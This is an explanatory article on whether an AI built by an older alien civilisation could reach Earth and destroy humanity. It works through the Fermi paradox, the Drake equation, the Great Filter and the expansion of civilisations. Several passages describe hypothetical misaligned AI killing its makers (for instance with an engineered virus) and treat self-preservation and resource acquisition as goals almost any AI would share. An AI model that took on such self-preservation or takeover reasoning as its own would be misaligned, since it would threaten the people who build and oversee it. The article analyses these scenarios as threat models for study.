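# The extinction risk from an older AI elsewhere in the universe

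## The argument that refusing to build AI would not keep humanity safe

The extinction risk from an older AI is the possibility that an AI which arose on another world, before any that humans build, will reach Earth and end human life. People raise it mostly in reply to the proposal that humans never build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than they are at nearly every intellectual task. Many people who worry about advanced AI are particularly concerned about misaligned superintelligence, whose goals are not the ones its makers would have wanted it to have. The reply is that refusing to build superintelligence removes only the danger that starts on Earth. Another species may have built one long ago, and humans without their own would have little defense if it arrived.

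The term "older AI" applies to a machine whether or not its makers are still alive, so it covers both one that killed them and one that still works faithfully for them.

An essay in Scientific American suggests that biological intelligence at the human level may be a brief phase, after which machines take over and keep developing for billions of years. If so, anyone who encounters an alien intelligence at a random point in its history would very probably find a machine rather than a biological creature. This assumes that alien history follows the course the essay expects for Earth, where machines have not yet taken over.

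### Soares's odds and Naudé's warning

In a 2022 essay that his colleague Rob Bensinger expanded from a shorter draft, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, considered what would happen if humans were magically unable to build superintelligence. He does not think humanity will in fact go without it forever, but in this hypothetical case he gives odds of 4:1, or 80%, that an alien species or an alien-built AI eventually overpowers humanity. That 80% consists of a 50% chance that evolved aliens do so and a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens does. He gives the remaining 20% to humans keeping control of their part of the universe.

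The split follows roughly from another of his guesses, that a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. A third of 80% is about 27%, which leaves 53% for the species that avoided this, and rounding gives 30 and 50. The calculation assumes that an AI that has killed its makers is about as likely to spread through space as a species that has kept its AI under control. It also implies that the "evolved aliens" in the 50% are mostly species that solved their own alignment problem and would have superintelligence on their side, so nearly the whole 80% belongs to the risk from an older AI in the broad sense.

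Soares calls these figures off-the-cuff and expects he would find some of them inconsistent if he thought longer. He publishes them because he thinks a shaky number is more informative than the word "unlikely". He admits he has hardly any argument for the one-third figure, and says he would have gone lower if humanity, the only technological species anyone has observed, did not seem so determined to destroy itself. The 80% is therefore one well-informed person's expectation, not an estimate from data. It is the probability of a loss of control, which is not quite the probability of extinction, because some of the futures that follow in his table of outcomes are good.

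The other explicit statement comes from the economist Naudé, whose *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls alien AI a neglected existential risk, meaning one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Naudé notes that Toby Ord's 2020 book surveying such risks gives this one a single paragraph and dismisses it. Naudé's earlier paper, *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, lists it among the topics that economists have ignored. A version of the 2023 paper appeared in 2024 in a Cambridge University Press volume on the economics of AI.

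His reasoning starts from the Copernican principle, the rule of thumb that nothing about the Earth's situation is special. He supposes that AI on Earth will go from narrow systems to self-improving ones, then to a superintelligence that makes all the highest-level decisions for the planet, and perhaps millions of years later to one that occupies the galaxy. If Earth is typical, the same has happened elsewhere, in some places with a head start of hundreds of millions of years. Any advanced civilisation humans meet will therefore probably be an AI. He gives two reasons to fear it. The first is the Dark Forest hypothesis, on which every civilisation hides, and destroys any other it discovers. The second is that the resources on any one planet run out, so civilisations have to compete for resources elsewhere.

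The argument relies heavily on the principle, which allows inferences about other planets from what is typical on Earth. But the later steps of the sequence have not occurred on Earth, so there is no example from which to make the inference. Naudé acknowledges this and presents the paper as a thought experiment.

Naudé puts the argument most sharply in a footnote. Without an AI of human level or above, he writes, humanity may eventually face extinction from an extraterrestrial one, unless another catastrophe destroys humanity first, but with such an AI it has at least a small probability of survival. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because it would hold even if humanity were likely to survive without such an AI and almost certain to die with one. A reader would need to know the probabilities before preferring either option. Naudé nevertheless uses the comparison to argue for developing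 AI faster. Soares has much the same fear but wants to delay superintelligence until someone knows how to align it.

### From Hawking's nomads to a paperclip maximiser

Worry about aliens in general is much older. In April 2010 the physicist Stephen Hawking advised humans, in a television series, to avoid contact with them. *Scientists weigh in on Stephen Hawking's alien warning* (Khan, 2010) quotes him comparing an alien visit to the landing of Columbus, which "didn't turn out very well for the Native Americans". Hawking imagined the visitors as nomads who had used up their own planet and lived in ships, moving from one refuelling stop to the next.

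A few months later a reply to Hawking appeared on an online forum. Its author found these aliens too human, and unconvincing even as humans. A people able to explore space in earnest would probably have become far more cooperative than the European colonists were. And a civilisation rich enough to cross interstellar space would hardly need to make the trip for what lies on Earth. (A commenter added that raiders would surely begin with all the unclaimed material in open space.)

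The author then based the threat instead on the possibility that aliens, whatever their character, might deliberately or accidentally create a paperclip maximiser. This is an AI that pursues only one arbitrary goal, proverbially making as many paperclips as possible. It would have a particular interest in Earth because humans might one day get in its way, for example by building a staple maximiser.

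That motive doesn't fit the modern argument well. A humanity that never builds superintelligence will never build the rival either, and so poses less of a threat to the machine, though the machine might have no way of knowing this. The argument avoids this problem if the machine is indifferent, with goals that give no weight to the survival of others but no wish to harm them. Such a machine would take the Earth's matter if it had a use for it, whether or not the inhabitants posed a threat.

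The 2010 post addressed a narrower topic than AI policy. It argued that people should stop sending deliberate messages to the stars, because friendly listeners would answer too late to be of much use, while an unfriendly one could destroy humanity however late it came. The writer did not know how probable that was, but thought that even a one-in-a-billion chance would justify some effort to spread the word. Commenters objected that an AI of this kind would send out a wave of colonisation in all directions whether or not it had heard from anyone. If they are right, keeping quiet would not make humanity safer, and the question becomes what humans could do when the wave arrives, which is the question Soares takes up.

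### Five premises and their product

Stated quickly, the argument sounds like one claim. It contains five, and every one of them has to hold:

- **E**: an older AI exists within reach, near enough that something no faster than light can eventually get here.
- **X**: it expands, sending machines outward from where it began.
- **A**: it arrives while humans still exist.
- **D**: what it does on arrival will kill them unless something stops it.
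- **F**: they fail to stop it.

The probability of extinction by an older AI is then

P = P(E) × P(X | E) × P(A | E, X) × P(D | E, X, A) × P(F | E, X, A, D)

where the upright bar means "given that". The second factor, for instance, is the chance that an older AI expands if there is one. Somebody who doubts that aliens exist should enter the doubt once, under E, and then set it aside for the other four.

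Some invented numbers show how multiplying the five probabilities affects the total. If each premise has a 90% probability, the total is only 59%. If P(E) drops to 5% and the other four stay at 90%, the total falls to 3.3%. Even if the other four were certain, it would be only 5%.

Soares's 80% is the probability that something overpowers humanity, so premise D, about killing, does not apply to it. The other four premises would have to average about 95% each to produce that figure. Soares does not reach it by multiplying, and people who split a forecast into steps tend to underestimate each step and get a total that is too low. Even so, anyone who accepts the 80% has to be nearly sure of all four premises.

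Most people would attack E first, because we see no sign of alien civilisations. The conflict between this absence and the expectation that there are many such civilisations is called the Fermi paradox. Naudé considers it almost certain, given the number of planets, that humans are not the only civilisation. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* instead finds a large probability of little or no alien life, even using the optimistic estimates in the existing literature. The number of planets alone cannot settle the question, because it has to be multiplied by the chance that a given planet produces life and then intelligence, and nobody knows that chance to within many powers of ten.

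The Great Filter is whatever makes it very improbable that dead matter develops into an expanding civilisation. The Conversation's *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact* proposes that AI is the filter, a threshold so hard to cross that most life never becomes spacefaring. It matters a lot for the present argument whether an AI that kills its makers then expands. If it breaks down or stays at home for good, it threatens nobody else, and this is consistent with our seeing no other civilisations. If it expands, it should be about as conspicuous as a living civilisation doing the same, so it does not explain why we see none.

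Premise X can look like the easiest of the five, because one expander is enough. The expander is usually assumed to use von Neumann probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local material and send them onward, so a single launch can in principle lead to endless expansion. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), if just one star in 100 quadrillion (a 1 followed by 17 zeros) had launched probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, they would have filled half the visible universe by now. At close to light speed, one star in 100 quintillion would be enough, a thousand times fewer.

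The same figures also count against the argument, because nobody sees a half-filled universe. Either launches have been too rare to fill half of it, or they have been too recent for their light to have reached Earth, or what spreads is hard to see.

A larger number of older AIs can also make it more likely that at least one expands. If a thousand existed and each had an independent 1% chance of expanding (invented figures again), the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%. This calculation assumes that the chances are independent. If a shared reason kept them all from expanding, such as intergalactic travel being impossible, having a thousand AIs instead of one would not make expansion more likely.

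Nothing carries matter or information faster than light, so distance sets a minimum delay before an expanding civilisation could reach Earth. Distance also affects how much warning there would be. Suppose a civilisation 1,000 light years away starts to expand towards Earth. Its light takes 1,000 years to get here. If the outer edge of the region it occupies advances at half the speed of light, it arrives after 2,000 years, which gives astronomers 1,000 years of warning. At 99% of the speed of light, it arrives after about 1,010 years, which gives them ten. If a civilisation expands fast enough, an empty sky is therefore poor evidence that it isn't on its way. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes this point in the title of his post on the economist Robin Hanson's model of expanding civilisations, *Once we can see them, it's too late*.

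A also requires that humans still exist to be found. Naudé's remark about another catastrophe allows for the possibility that they won't. Soares's split has no separate share for humans dying out early from other causes. He thinks humans would probably do all right if nobody else destroyed them.

Whether an older AI would try to kill humans (D) is a separate question from whether anyone could stop it (F). A powerful older AI might leave humans alone, either because its makers' values survive in it or because it has no use for this planet. F would then hardly matter, since there would be nothing to stop. For F, Soares relies on the distance between minds. Humans hold fewer than ten items in working memory, and he finds it absurd to expect them to match something that might attend to millions of complex thoughts at once. This is persuasive if both sides have equal equipment and time to prepare.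 But a humanity without AI might have had hundreds of millions of years to prepare, and might by then have spread over many stars, which Soares himself thinks people of ordinary intelligence could manage. He gives odds, but no separate argument, on whether numbers and dispersal could make up for the gap in intelligence.

### This century, ever, and after building AI

People who discuss the risk often switch between time frames, but distance limits what could happen before 2100. Nothing that sets out today from more than 74 light years away can arrive by then. If it is responding to something humans do today, the limit is 37 light years, because a signal has to reach it first. A catastrophe before 2100 therefore requires an older AI nearby, something that left its home long ago and happens to be about to arrive, a machine already in the Solar System, or a message already on its way that does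 harm through what people build or run when they receive it.

Even a tiny yearly risk that an older AI destroys humanity can add up to near certainty over a long enough time. The hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard rate h, the cumulative risk, or the chance that the event happens within t years, is 1 − (1 − h)^t. Soares imagines a meeting with aliens hundreds of millions or billions of years from now. If his 80% is the cumulative risk over one billion years at a constant hazard rate, that rate is about 1.6 in a billion per year, or roughly one in six million per century. The constant rate is assumed to simplify the arithmetic, and a front that is still far away would make the near-term risk lower, possibly zero. The estimate still shows that a person can consistently believe both that an older AI will probably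 overpower a humanity without AI and that nobody now alive has any practical reason to fear one.

This is a particular problem for Naudé, whose recommendations concern how fast to develop AI now. He cites an expectation that humans will meet an expanding civilisation in around 500 million years, which he calls soon on cosmic timescales. That leaves time for many decisions about AI, including one to wait ten thousand years before building it.

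A high risk for a humanity without AI does not by itself show that building AI helps, because building it brings different risks. The builders first have to get through their own-AI risk, the chance that AI built on Earth causes human extinction or permanent loss of human control. If they do, Soares expects them to be in a strong position. By the time they meet aliens, both parties should have reached the limits of technology, and he thinks that at that level trade is more beneficial than war, even between peoples who dislike each other.

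Building AI might also provoke the attack it was supposed to guard against. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* considers the possibility that aliens are already observing Earth and mostly hiding the fact. Such observers would probably not let humans create a paperclip maximiser that could consume the galaxy, and it is unclear whether they would stop the project peacefully or by annihilating everyone. In that case, humanity would face the greatest danger from aliens if it built AI carelessly, and may be left in peace if it refused to build it. This argument requires the observers to be close by, because observers 1,000 light years away would not learn of the project for another thousand years.

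## Whether an older AI is likely to exist

For an older AI to exist, another technological civilisation must have arisen before humans build a superintelligence, and a thinking machine it made must still be running. Whether such a civilisation ever arose is more doubtful than whether it would have left a machine behind.

### From planets to civilisations

Naudé begins with astronomers' estimates of about 2 × 10^19 rocky planets around Sun-like stars and another 7 × 10^20 around M-dwarfs, which are smaller and dimmer. Perhaps 22% of Sun-like stars have an Earth-sized planet at a distance where water can be liquid. He writes that if intelligent life arose on only 1% of these planets, the universe would contain billions of alien civilisations, though 1% of 2 × 10^19 is actually 200 million billion. If Earth is as typical as he assumes, the older civilisations should be superintelligences by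 now.

No measurement supports the 1% figure, which sounds cautious because a 1% chance is small in everyday life. If the true chance is one in 10^30, very probably none of the planets in Naudé's count would produce intelligent life.

Earth's history is less useful than one might expect for estimating how often intelligence arises, because anyone who asks must live on a planet where it did, whether that happens on one planet in a hundred or happened only once in the universe. Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, therefore omit the evolution of humans from their calculation, though they admit that the matter is unsettled.

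### Why multiplying best guesses misleads

The usual tool for such estimates is the Drake equation, which gives the number of civilisations in the Milky Way that astronomers could detect now:

number = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

Here R is the number of stars that form each year, fp is the fraction of stars with planets, and ne is the average number of habitable planets per star with planets. fl is the fraction of those habitable planets where life starts, fi is the fraction of planets with life where it becomes intelligent, and fc is the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. L is the number of years they stay detectable. Most people who use the equation enter their best guess for each factor and multiply.

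*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, explains how an average estimate of the number of civilisations can hide a large chance that there are none. For a simplified example with one unknown, suppose someone thinks it equally likely that one star in ten has a civilisation and that one star in 10^30 does. The average of the two is one in twenty, which predicts 5 billion civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. Yet this person should give a 50% chance to there being none, since at one star in 10^30 the galaxy would almost certainly be empty. The average is still high because nearly all of it comes from the one-in-ten possibility.

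"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a toy model in which the chance that a star has a civilisation is the product of nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each factor is 0.1, and multiplying these guesses gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that it has none would be 3.7 × 10^-44. Drawing each factor at random from its range instead, many times over, gives an empty galaxy 21.45% of the time. The average is still 100 civilisations, but half of the draws give an expected number below about nine, because the product is very small when even a few factors are low together.

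"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives every factor in the Drake equation a range. Astronomers know the rate of star formation (R), the fraction of stars with planets (fp) and the number of suitable planets per system (ne) fairly well, so these ranges span only a factor of ten or a hundred. The lifetime of a detectable civilisation (L) runs from 100 years to 10 billion. The most uncertain factor is fl, the fraction of suitable planets on which life starts. If life needs a long molecule to come together by chance, the odds fall exponentially with the molecule's length, so a modest uncertainty about the length becomes an enormous uncertainty about the odds. The paper describes the rate at which life starts with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on one origin of life per planet, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. In half of the random draws from this curve, life starts on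 most suitable planets. In most of the other half, it is so rare that the observable universe contains no second civilisation.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" estimates an average of 27 million civilisations in the Milky Way, but a median of 0.32. It gives a 52% chance that humans are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that they are alone in the observable universe, before counting the failure to find aliens as evidence. These figures depend partly on the width of the bell curve for how often life begins. That width is a judgement about how little biologists know, and somebody who thinks biologists know more could choose a narrower curve. But drawing at random from other researchers' published guesses for each factor still gives a 30% chance of being alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance of being alone in the observable universe.

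The failure to find aliens raises these probabilities by an amount that depends on what exactly one takes astronomers to have ruled out:

| What astronomers have ruled out | Alone in the Milky Way | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 52% | 38% |
| A civilisation at any of 1,000 stars studied | 53% | 39% |
| A civilisation within about 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| A civilisation using most of the starlight in any of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
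| Interstellar settlers who reached our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The failure to detect radio signals is only weak evidence against the existence of an older AI. According to *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* (2026), radio searches have covered only a modest percentage of the few hundred thousand nearby stars worth observing, although ordinary sky surveys could have picked up strong, continuous signals aimed at Earth.

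The bottom row applies for anyone who is sure that older AIs expand. If one had arisen in the Milky Way, it would probably have had time to fill the galaxy, so the absence of settlers greatly lowers the chance of another civilisation, to 0.4% in this galaxy and 15% in the observable universe. The more confident people are that an older AI would expand (premise X), the less confident they can therefore be that one exists (premise E). The highest figure after any of these searches is 61%, for another civilisation anywhere in the observable universe, which is still below Soares's 80%.

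Two things could weaken this comparison. First, more civilisations may arise in the long period that Soares has in mind. That supports his figure if life is only moderately rare, but if life starts on one planet in 10^40, a few billion more years make almost no difference. Second, settlers might have prevented humans from evolving if they had come. In that case humans could only have observed their absence, and people disagree about how much such an observation proves.

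### The expected number of expanding civilisations

Verendel and Häggström use a shorter formula, which separates the steps up to the present human stage from those after it. The expected number of civilisations that become conspicuous is

N × p × q

N is the number of planets in the observable universe that could support life, perhaps 10^22. Such a planet has probability p of developing life and then a technological civilisation like today's human one. Such a civilisation has probability q of later becoming noticeable to astronomers everywhere in the observable universe. Naudé takes q to be the probability that it colonises its galaxy.

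Suppose N is the number of planets, p is the chance that a planet produces a civilisation like ours, and q is the chance that such a civilisation becomes conspicuous. Astronomers have noticed no conspicuous civilisation, so the expected number, N × p × q, can hardly be much more than 1. If the expected number were 10, the chance of there being none would be about 1 in 22,000. With N at 10^22, p × q is at most about one in 10^22. If p alone is that small, humans may well be the only civilisation at their level, and q could be anything up to 1. If p is one in a million, 10^16 planets have produced or will produce a civilisation like ours, and at most about one in 10^16 of those becomes conspicuous.

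Naudé's 1% would make p one in a hundred. There would then be 10^20 civilisations at the human level, and q could be no more than about one in 10^20. Other civilisations would almost certainly exist, but such a small q contradicts his argument that competition for resources drives civilisations to colonise their galaxies. Later in the same paper, Naudé uses this formula to infer from the empty sky that p is very small, which is difficult to reconcile with 1%.

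A forum post, *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, argues more generally that if Earth is typical and AI here will keep advancing until it transforms everything around it, astronomers should see the results of the same process elsewhere. They don't, so either Earth is unusual or AI progress levels off before that point.

If p is the tiny factor, there are no older AIs of any kind, but if it is q, there could be a huge number of old machines that stay at home or spread without leaving visible signs. A tiny q would also be bad news for humans, because it would mean that almost every civilisation that reached their present stage failed or stopped soon afterwards. Which factor is tiny makes little difference to the danger from a conspicuous expanding civilisation, since the limit applies to the product of p and q.

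*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* supports a tiny p. When people learn that a product is small, they should mostly lower the factor they knew least about, which here is fl. In the calculation behind the bottom row of the table, the median for fl falls by a factor of about 10^37, while the median for L, the lifetime, hardly changes. Our failure to detect other civilisations is therefore only weak evidence that civilisations are short-lived. This could change if biologists narrowed the uncertainty about the early steps to less than seven powers of ten.

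Discovering microbes on another planet would also be informative, but it is unclear whether it should raise or lower one's estimate of q. It would suggest that p is larger than it seemed, and since p × q has to stay small, q would have to be smaller. Verendel and Häggström find that this reasoning works if the chances of the various steps are independent. It fails if the chances rise and fall together, as they might if universes are either generally friendly to complexity or generally sterile. Finding microbes should then raise one's estimate of q as well. Verendel and Häggström consider perfect correlation too extreme, but they also call all conclusions from such a calculation highly tentative.

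The post *sia says ai is no big threat* applies the formula to AI on Earth. An AI that went on to transform much of the reachable universe would have passed the Great Filter. If humans are about to build one, everything that makes such an outcome improbable must lie in steps they have already passed. The post argues that a filter as strong as the observed one is evidence for difficult steps both behind and ahead of humans, and so against an AI explosion of this size. According to the post, the case is much stronger under the Self-Indication Assumption, roughly the rule that people should favour theories on which more observers are in their position. Such theories have many civilisations at the human stage, so p is large and q must be tiny. By the same reasoning, very few of those other civilisations would have produced an expanding AI. Philosophers disagree about the rule, and the argument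 is much weaker without it.

### Why the survivors would probably be machines

The astronomer Martin Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio expect that if other civilisations did arise, machines would outlast biological intelligence (*Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, Scientific American). They reason that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and power of organic brains, and that humans may already be close to those limits. Computers have no such limits, and may overtake humans within another century or two.

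If a civilisation spends 10,000 years in biological form and its machines then last a billion years, someone who finds it at a random moment has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of seeing the biological phase. Many civilisations could be far into the machine phase, because life around a star older than the Sun might have had a head start of a billion years or more. The machines would not need water or an atmosphere, and Rees and Livio expect them to leave their home planets for deep space.

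The historian of science Steven Dick also wrote of a "postbiological universe", and Naudé cites Seth Shostak, an astronomer who works on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), among those who expect advanced aliens to be machines.

The argument assumes that machines can match and exceed brains, that civilisations build them, and that the machines last. The 1 in 100,000 figure depends most on the third assumption. If machines usually broke down within a century of losing their makers, the biological phase would be the longer one and the figure would no longer hold.

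Dougan (2026) argues in *The Great Filter hypothesis* that contraception and medicine lead intelligent species to dwindle while machines take over more of their work, and that the machines stop when the last of their makers has died. He infers from the absence of machines colonising the galaxy that machines never become conscious and remain mere tools. This doesn't follow, because a von Neumann probe must be able to mine, build and navigate, and nobody has shown that any of these requires consciousness.

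There may be a limit to how far technology can advance. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) considers how such a limit might explain why we have not detected other civilisations, by affecting both the signs they leave and their reasons for exploring. If the limit ruled out superintelligence, or machines that can maintain themselves for millions of years, the long machine phase would never begin.

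Doubting that AI usually turns on its makers is no reason to lower P(E). *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* lists three possibilities: the AI remains a helper under biological control, it develops alongside its makers as an equal, or it takes over. In all three cases, it would count as an older AI.

### Whether AI could explain the empty sky

The radio astronomer Michael Garrett has proposed that AI is why nobody is out there. His 2024 paper, *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, describes two ways AI could end a civilisation. Rival groups may put it in charge of weapons, and its rapid decisions could turn a conflict into a nuclear war. Or a later superintelligence may see its makers as a nuisance and kill them, for instance with an engineered virus. A species with settlements on several planets might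 survive either disaster, but space travel advances much more slowly than AI, so disaster is likely to come before the settlements do.

Garrett concludes that a civilisation remains detectable for only 100 to 200 years. He puts R × fp × ne at about 0.1 per year and takes an optimistic 0.1 for fl, fi and fc combined. The number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way is then 0.01 × L, or one or two at any time, which fits SETI's failure to find any. But this fit is weak evidence that AI shortens civilisations' lifetimes. Garrett notes that biologists suggest values for fl, fi and fc that are many powers of ten lower than his, and with those values the galaxy would look empty whatever effect AI had.

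The proposal also has to explain why we don't see the machines, since an AI that kills its makers can still expand. *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015) made this objection before Garrett's paper. It argued that humans have neither seen such an AI nor fallen victim to one, so the destruction of civilisations by their own AI cannot be the main part of the filter. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) makes the same objection to Garrett's version, arguing that the activities of a surviving machine culture should also be visible.

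Garrett writes that a post-biological civilisation would be especially well adapted to space and could spread through the galaxy. Because astronomers see no civilisation on that scale, he infers that the filter stops machines as well as their makers. A nuclear war could do this if it happened while AI still depended on its makers to keep it running. The superintelligence that kills its makers with a virus is harder to reconcile with this inference, since Garrett finds it hard to imagine that such a system would still need them. Something else would have to destroy it or stop it from spreading.

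The filter would also have to be extremely reliable. Garrett's optimistic numbers imply that a new civilisation appears in the Milky Way about once a century. Over the galaxy's roughly 10 billion years, that makes 100 million civilisations. If even one in a million had left behind an AI that expanded, there would have been a hundred such AIs in this galaxy alone. The early galaxy may have been less hospitable, but removing half of its history only halves the number. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) reports an argument that a filter cannot explain the absence of self-replicating probes if it comes after a civilisation has built them, since the probes would carry on without their makers.

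A year later, in *Blink and you'll miss it*, Garrett (2025) offered a nearly opposite explanation, that advanced civilisations may be abundant and long-lived but detectable only briefly. He supposes that a technology improves about a millionfold between becoming detectable from another star and ceasing to be detectable. That takes about 20 doublings, so the detectable period lasts about 500 years if each doubling takes 25 years, 100 years if it takes five, and 20 years if it takes one. He thinks a doubling every year is possible for a civilisation run by superintelligence.

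Garrett puts this period into the Drake equation in place of L and keeps the same 0.01. The lack of detected signals is now consistent with a galaxy full of old machines, whereas in his 2024 model it was consistent with one where the machines had died with their makers. We can't tell these cases apart from the number of detectable signals, but the difference matters a great deal to the risk from an older AI. The new model works best for signals such as radio transmissions, which a civilisation can replace with something harder to detect. It works less well for an AI that rebuilds star systems, and Garrett recommends searching for the waste heat of very large structures.

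In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, a preprint, Ivliev (2026), an independent researcher in Vienna, argues instead that AI makes the Fermi paradox worse. He thinks the decisive threshold is when a civilisation's machines can maintain and extend their own industry in space, and guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from it. Beyond that threshold, sending small probes to other stars takes so few resources that at least some civilisations would do it, even if most refused. Since nobody has found any such probes, Ivliev thinks the likeliest explanation is that no old, stable civilisation crossed the threshold close enough to have reached the Solar System. The alternatives are that civilisations that crossed it spread very thinly, are here but undetected, or all hold back for the same reason.

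If Ivliev is right, P(E) is low for this part of the galaxy. But he also expects any expansion to be quiet, with small probes that lie dormant for long periods, copy themselves only within limits and give off little heat. The quieter the expansion, the less our failure to detect it counts as evidence against it. He admits that quiet expansion may be hard to distinguish from no expansion, and that the searches that could best test for it, which look for small artefacts on the Moon, on asteroids and in stable orbits, remain underdeveloped.

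## Whether it would expand, and how fast

The usual reason for expecting an older AI to leave its own star is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will share many intermediate ones. Lane, in *Self-Preservation and Information*, follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in naming staying in existence and gathering resources as two goals that almost any intelligent agent would have. A machine built to make paperclips makes none after someone switches it off, and it makes more if it controls more metal. A machine built to prove theorems also has to stay on, and it can prove more if it has more metal for building computers.

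*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) argues that more resources are useful on nearly any theory of what is valuable. If value lies in states of the world, such as happy minds or stored knowledge, more matter and energy will produce more of it. If value lies in doing things, every action has to change something, which also uses resources. One star has limited resources, so an agent that always prefers more has a reason to go to other stars.

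A civilisation might also expand for safety. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, point out that a single supernova could kill a civilisation living at a few neighbouring stars, and that one confined to a single galaxy could destroy itself in a war. They also describe how a race to expand could start without greed. Each civilisation might be happy to leave the universe empty, but none can be sure that the others will, and since expanding takes few resources, the safest course is to do it first. Naudé quotes a similar argument that even a peaceful species should colonise its neighbourhood in self-defence.

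Some of the other motives for expansion that Armstrong and Sandberg list depend on divisions within a civilization. A religious group may want to settle the universe, or a persecuted one may want to escape, and the majority may then send "police probes" everywhere to stop them. A single AI without factions would have fewer such reasons to expand.

Lane doubts that anyone would colonise other stars for their resources, because recycling and mining at home would be cheaper than shipping matter across interstellar space. This is a good objection to interstellar trade, but an AI that values paperclips wherever they are can build its factory where the metal is instead of shipping anything.

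### Goals that give it little reason to leave

The argument is much weaker for an AI with a bounded goal, one it can fully achieve with limited means. If the goal is to run one city well for a billion years, a second star would hardly help. Sandberg and colleagues accept that such stay-at-home civilisations may be common. They add that staying at home is risky if expansive neighbours exist, so an AI with a modest goal might still occupy nearby stars to protect that goal. The argument would fail completely only if the AI also tolerated a small chance of failure.

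Goals tied to one place are another exception. An AI might care only about its home planet, or only about things that remain in contact with home. The second goal would limit how far the AI expands more than it would keep the AI from leaving. The expansion of space will cut galaxy clusters off from one another in roughly 100 billion years, and Sandberg and colleagues conclude that an AI which values contact would gain little beyond its own supercluster, which still contains a great many galaxies.

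An AI that strongly discounts the future would also stay at home. Suppose it values a benefit 1% less for every year of delay. A benefit that arrives after 100,000 years, about the time light takes to cross the Milky Way, would then be worth about 10^436 times less than the same benefit today, and no prize would be large enough to make up for the delay. Sandberg and colleagues reply that a machine could switch itself off while it waits, so that the time would feel short, and that a safe civilisation has less reason to discount. They also suspect that only patient civilisations ever take on projects of this size. That would explain why any expanding AI is patient, but we still wouldn't know what fraction of older AIs are patient.

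Nobody knows how common these exceptions are. The paperclip maximiser expands because its inventors gave it an unlimited goal, so it is poor evidence about the goals a real AI would have.

### Colonising the universe with six hours of sunlight

An AI whose goals favoured expansion might still stay at home if leaving took too many resources. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated the resources needed by planning a launch from the Solar System to every galaxy that a probe can still reach. They assume that engineers will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature, and that any task a person can do can be automated. They describe the plan as a human project to show how easily an alien civilisation could do the same.

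The material comes from Mercury. Machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface, which power the mining and launch of material into orbit to make more solar collectors. These beam power back to speed up the mining. If each batch takes five years to process and place, and half of the planet is usable, Mercury is gone after about 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four. The result is a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors around the Sun. The usable material is enough for mirrors half a millimetre thick, and Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into useful power.

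Most of the probe's weight is there to stop it. The part that matters on arrival is the replicator, the machine that will copy itself, and they give it a mass of 30 grams including its AI. (Their comparison is an acorn, which weighs as little as a gram and builds a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns.) Electromagnetic guns launch the probe with 50% efficiency, so it carries no fuel for acceleration. But at the other end there is no gun to catch it, and it has to slow down with a rocket. The rocket equation gives the starting mass:

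starting mass = final mass × exp(artanh(v/c) ÷ (u/c))

Here v is the speed the rocket has to lose, c is the speed of light and u is the effective speed of the exhaust. The function artanh grows without limit as v approaches c. They put u at about 4% of light speed for a fission rocket, 8% for fusion and 57% for antimatter. Stopping 30 grams from half the speed of light with fission takes about 31 tonnes. From 99% of light speed, the same rocket would have to weigh more than Jupiter, so they match each type of rocket to a speed it can handle:

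| Braking rocket | Speed | Probe mass | Furthest reach, at today's distances | Galaxies in reach | Probes per galaxy | Launch energy | Time to collect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of light speed | 35 tonnes | 4.0 billion light years | 116 million | 2 | 1.1 × 10^29 J | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion light years | 762 million | 2 | 1.4 × 10^30 J | 6 hours |
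| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 13.3 billion light years | 4.1 billion | 40 | 5.3 × 10^29 J | 2.3 hours |

The title of their paper comes from the fusion case, which is the most expensive because its probes are both heavy and fast.

When a replicator arrives, it settles on an asteroid or planet, gathers sunlight, and builds a larger factory and eventually another Dyson swarm. It then sends probes to nearly every star in its galaxy. In this plan, two or three generations of copies are enough for every star within reach, and nearly all the time is spent travelling. In earlier plans, colonists hopped from each star to the next.

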